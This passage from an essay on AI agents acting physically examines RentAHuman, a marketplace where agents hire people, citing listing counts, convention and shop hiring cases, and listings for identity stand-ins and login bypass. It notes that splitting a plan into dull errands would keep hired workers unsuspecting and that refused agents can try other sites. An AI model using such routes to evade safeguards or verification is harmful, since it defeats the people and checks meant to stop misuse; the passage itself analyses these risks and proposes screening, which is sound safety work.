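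Control at the provider is therefore much better at preventing accidents than at stopping determined attackers. Most people who give an agent free access to their email or laboratory will use whichever model is convenient, and its provider can protect them, but an attacker can choose the model with the fewest restrictions.

### People are already for hire

An AI agent that can send messages and pay can already act physically by hiring a person, though people who worry about new channels usually assume that AI has few ways to do so today. Websites for hiring strangers existed long before agents could use them, and some of the work was always dubious. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) cites earlier research in which about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelancing site, involved abuse such as creating fake accounts.

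In February 2026, a site called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents hire people. An agent can connect through an MCP server or another programming interface, search for workers by skill and location, and post a job. The site holds the payment until the worker has finished. By early December, RentAHuman claimed more than 787,000 profiles, which together listed over 100 countries.

It is hard to tell how many of the jobs come from agents. Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 public listings on 20 February and found that 99 of them, about a third, came through the MCP server or the programming interface. The share of automated listings could be higher, because software can also post through the ordinary website, but the share from agents acting on their own could be much lower, because a person can use a programming interface too. Some accounts posted in rapid bursts or reused another account's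 template, which suggests automation but doesn't show whether a person or an agent chose the task.

*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports a later count by Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Of 779 listings, 676 were labeled "human" and 72 "agent". These labels are weak evidence of who posted a listing, because in February 300 of the 303 listings were labeled "human", including every one that came through the MCP server or the programming interface. RentAHuman's founder told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from people who run or use agents, which is plausible but can't be checked by outsiders.

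The amount of work is small. Mehta and Deshkumar's figures imply that workers had filled only about 295 of the 12,049 places, although people had applied nearly 51,000 times. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports more than 11,000 job ads. That figure may count places rather than listings, since one listing can offer hundreds of places and the site's own total of "bounties" in February exactly matched the number of places. More than 90% of the February listings allowed remote work, which means many had no local physical effect.

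A few agents do seem to have hired people for physical work. Semafor describes one that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low and paid somebody to deliver more. Lichtenberg reports that an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers for a shop that Andon Labs runs in San Francisco. At a café the company also runs, an agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Andon Labs formally employs the shop workers and guarantees their pay, so the agent hires through a company that has legal duties. There may be no such intermediary when an agent hires someone for a one-off job on a website.

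A hired person who finds a task suspicious can refuse it or call the police, which a robot arm can't do. But workers usually see only their own task. Pérez Colomé found a listing that paid €9 to walk slowly in circles outside the city hall in Porto for ten minutes and film it. The listing gave no reason, and somebody did it. If a plan were divided into errands this dull, each worker would have very little reason to be suspicious.

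Some listings were already for work that would weaken other gates. Mehta and Deshkumar found four for people to stand in for someone else's identity, at a median of $60 an hour, and one for getting around a login check. A DNA company or a bank that carefully verifies its customer gains little if the customer is a real person acting for somebody else.

The marketplace could act as a gate. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 listings with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after labelling the listings and tested them on the same ones, so the rules would probably do worse on new listings, especially if posters reworded their requests. Still, the site had no such screening at the time, and even imperfect rules would have caught the most obvious abuse. But an agent refused there could try another site or email someone.

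There were already many routes to ordinary physical acts, such as carrying a parcel or pressing a button, before robots or laboratory drivers were involved. Automation makes those acts cheaper and faster, and removes a person who might have objected. Only acts that need something scarce have few control points. For example, a hired stranger can walk into a laboratory supplier's shop, but can't make a long strand of DNA by hand or switch off half a million car chargers.
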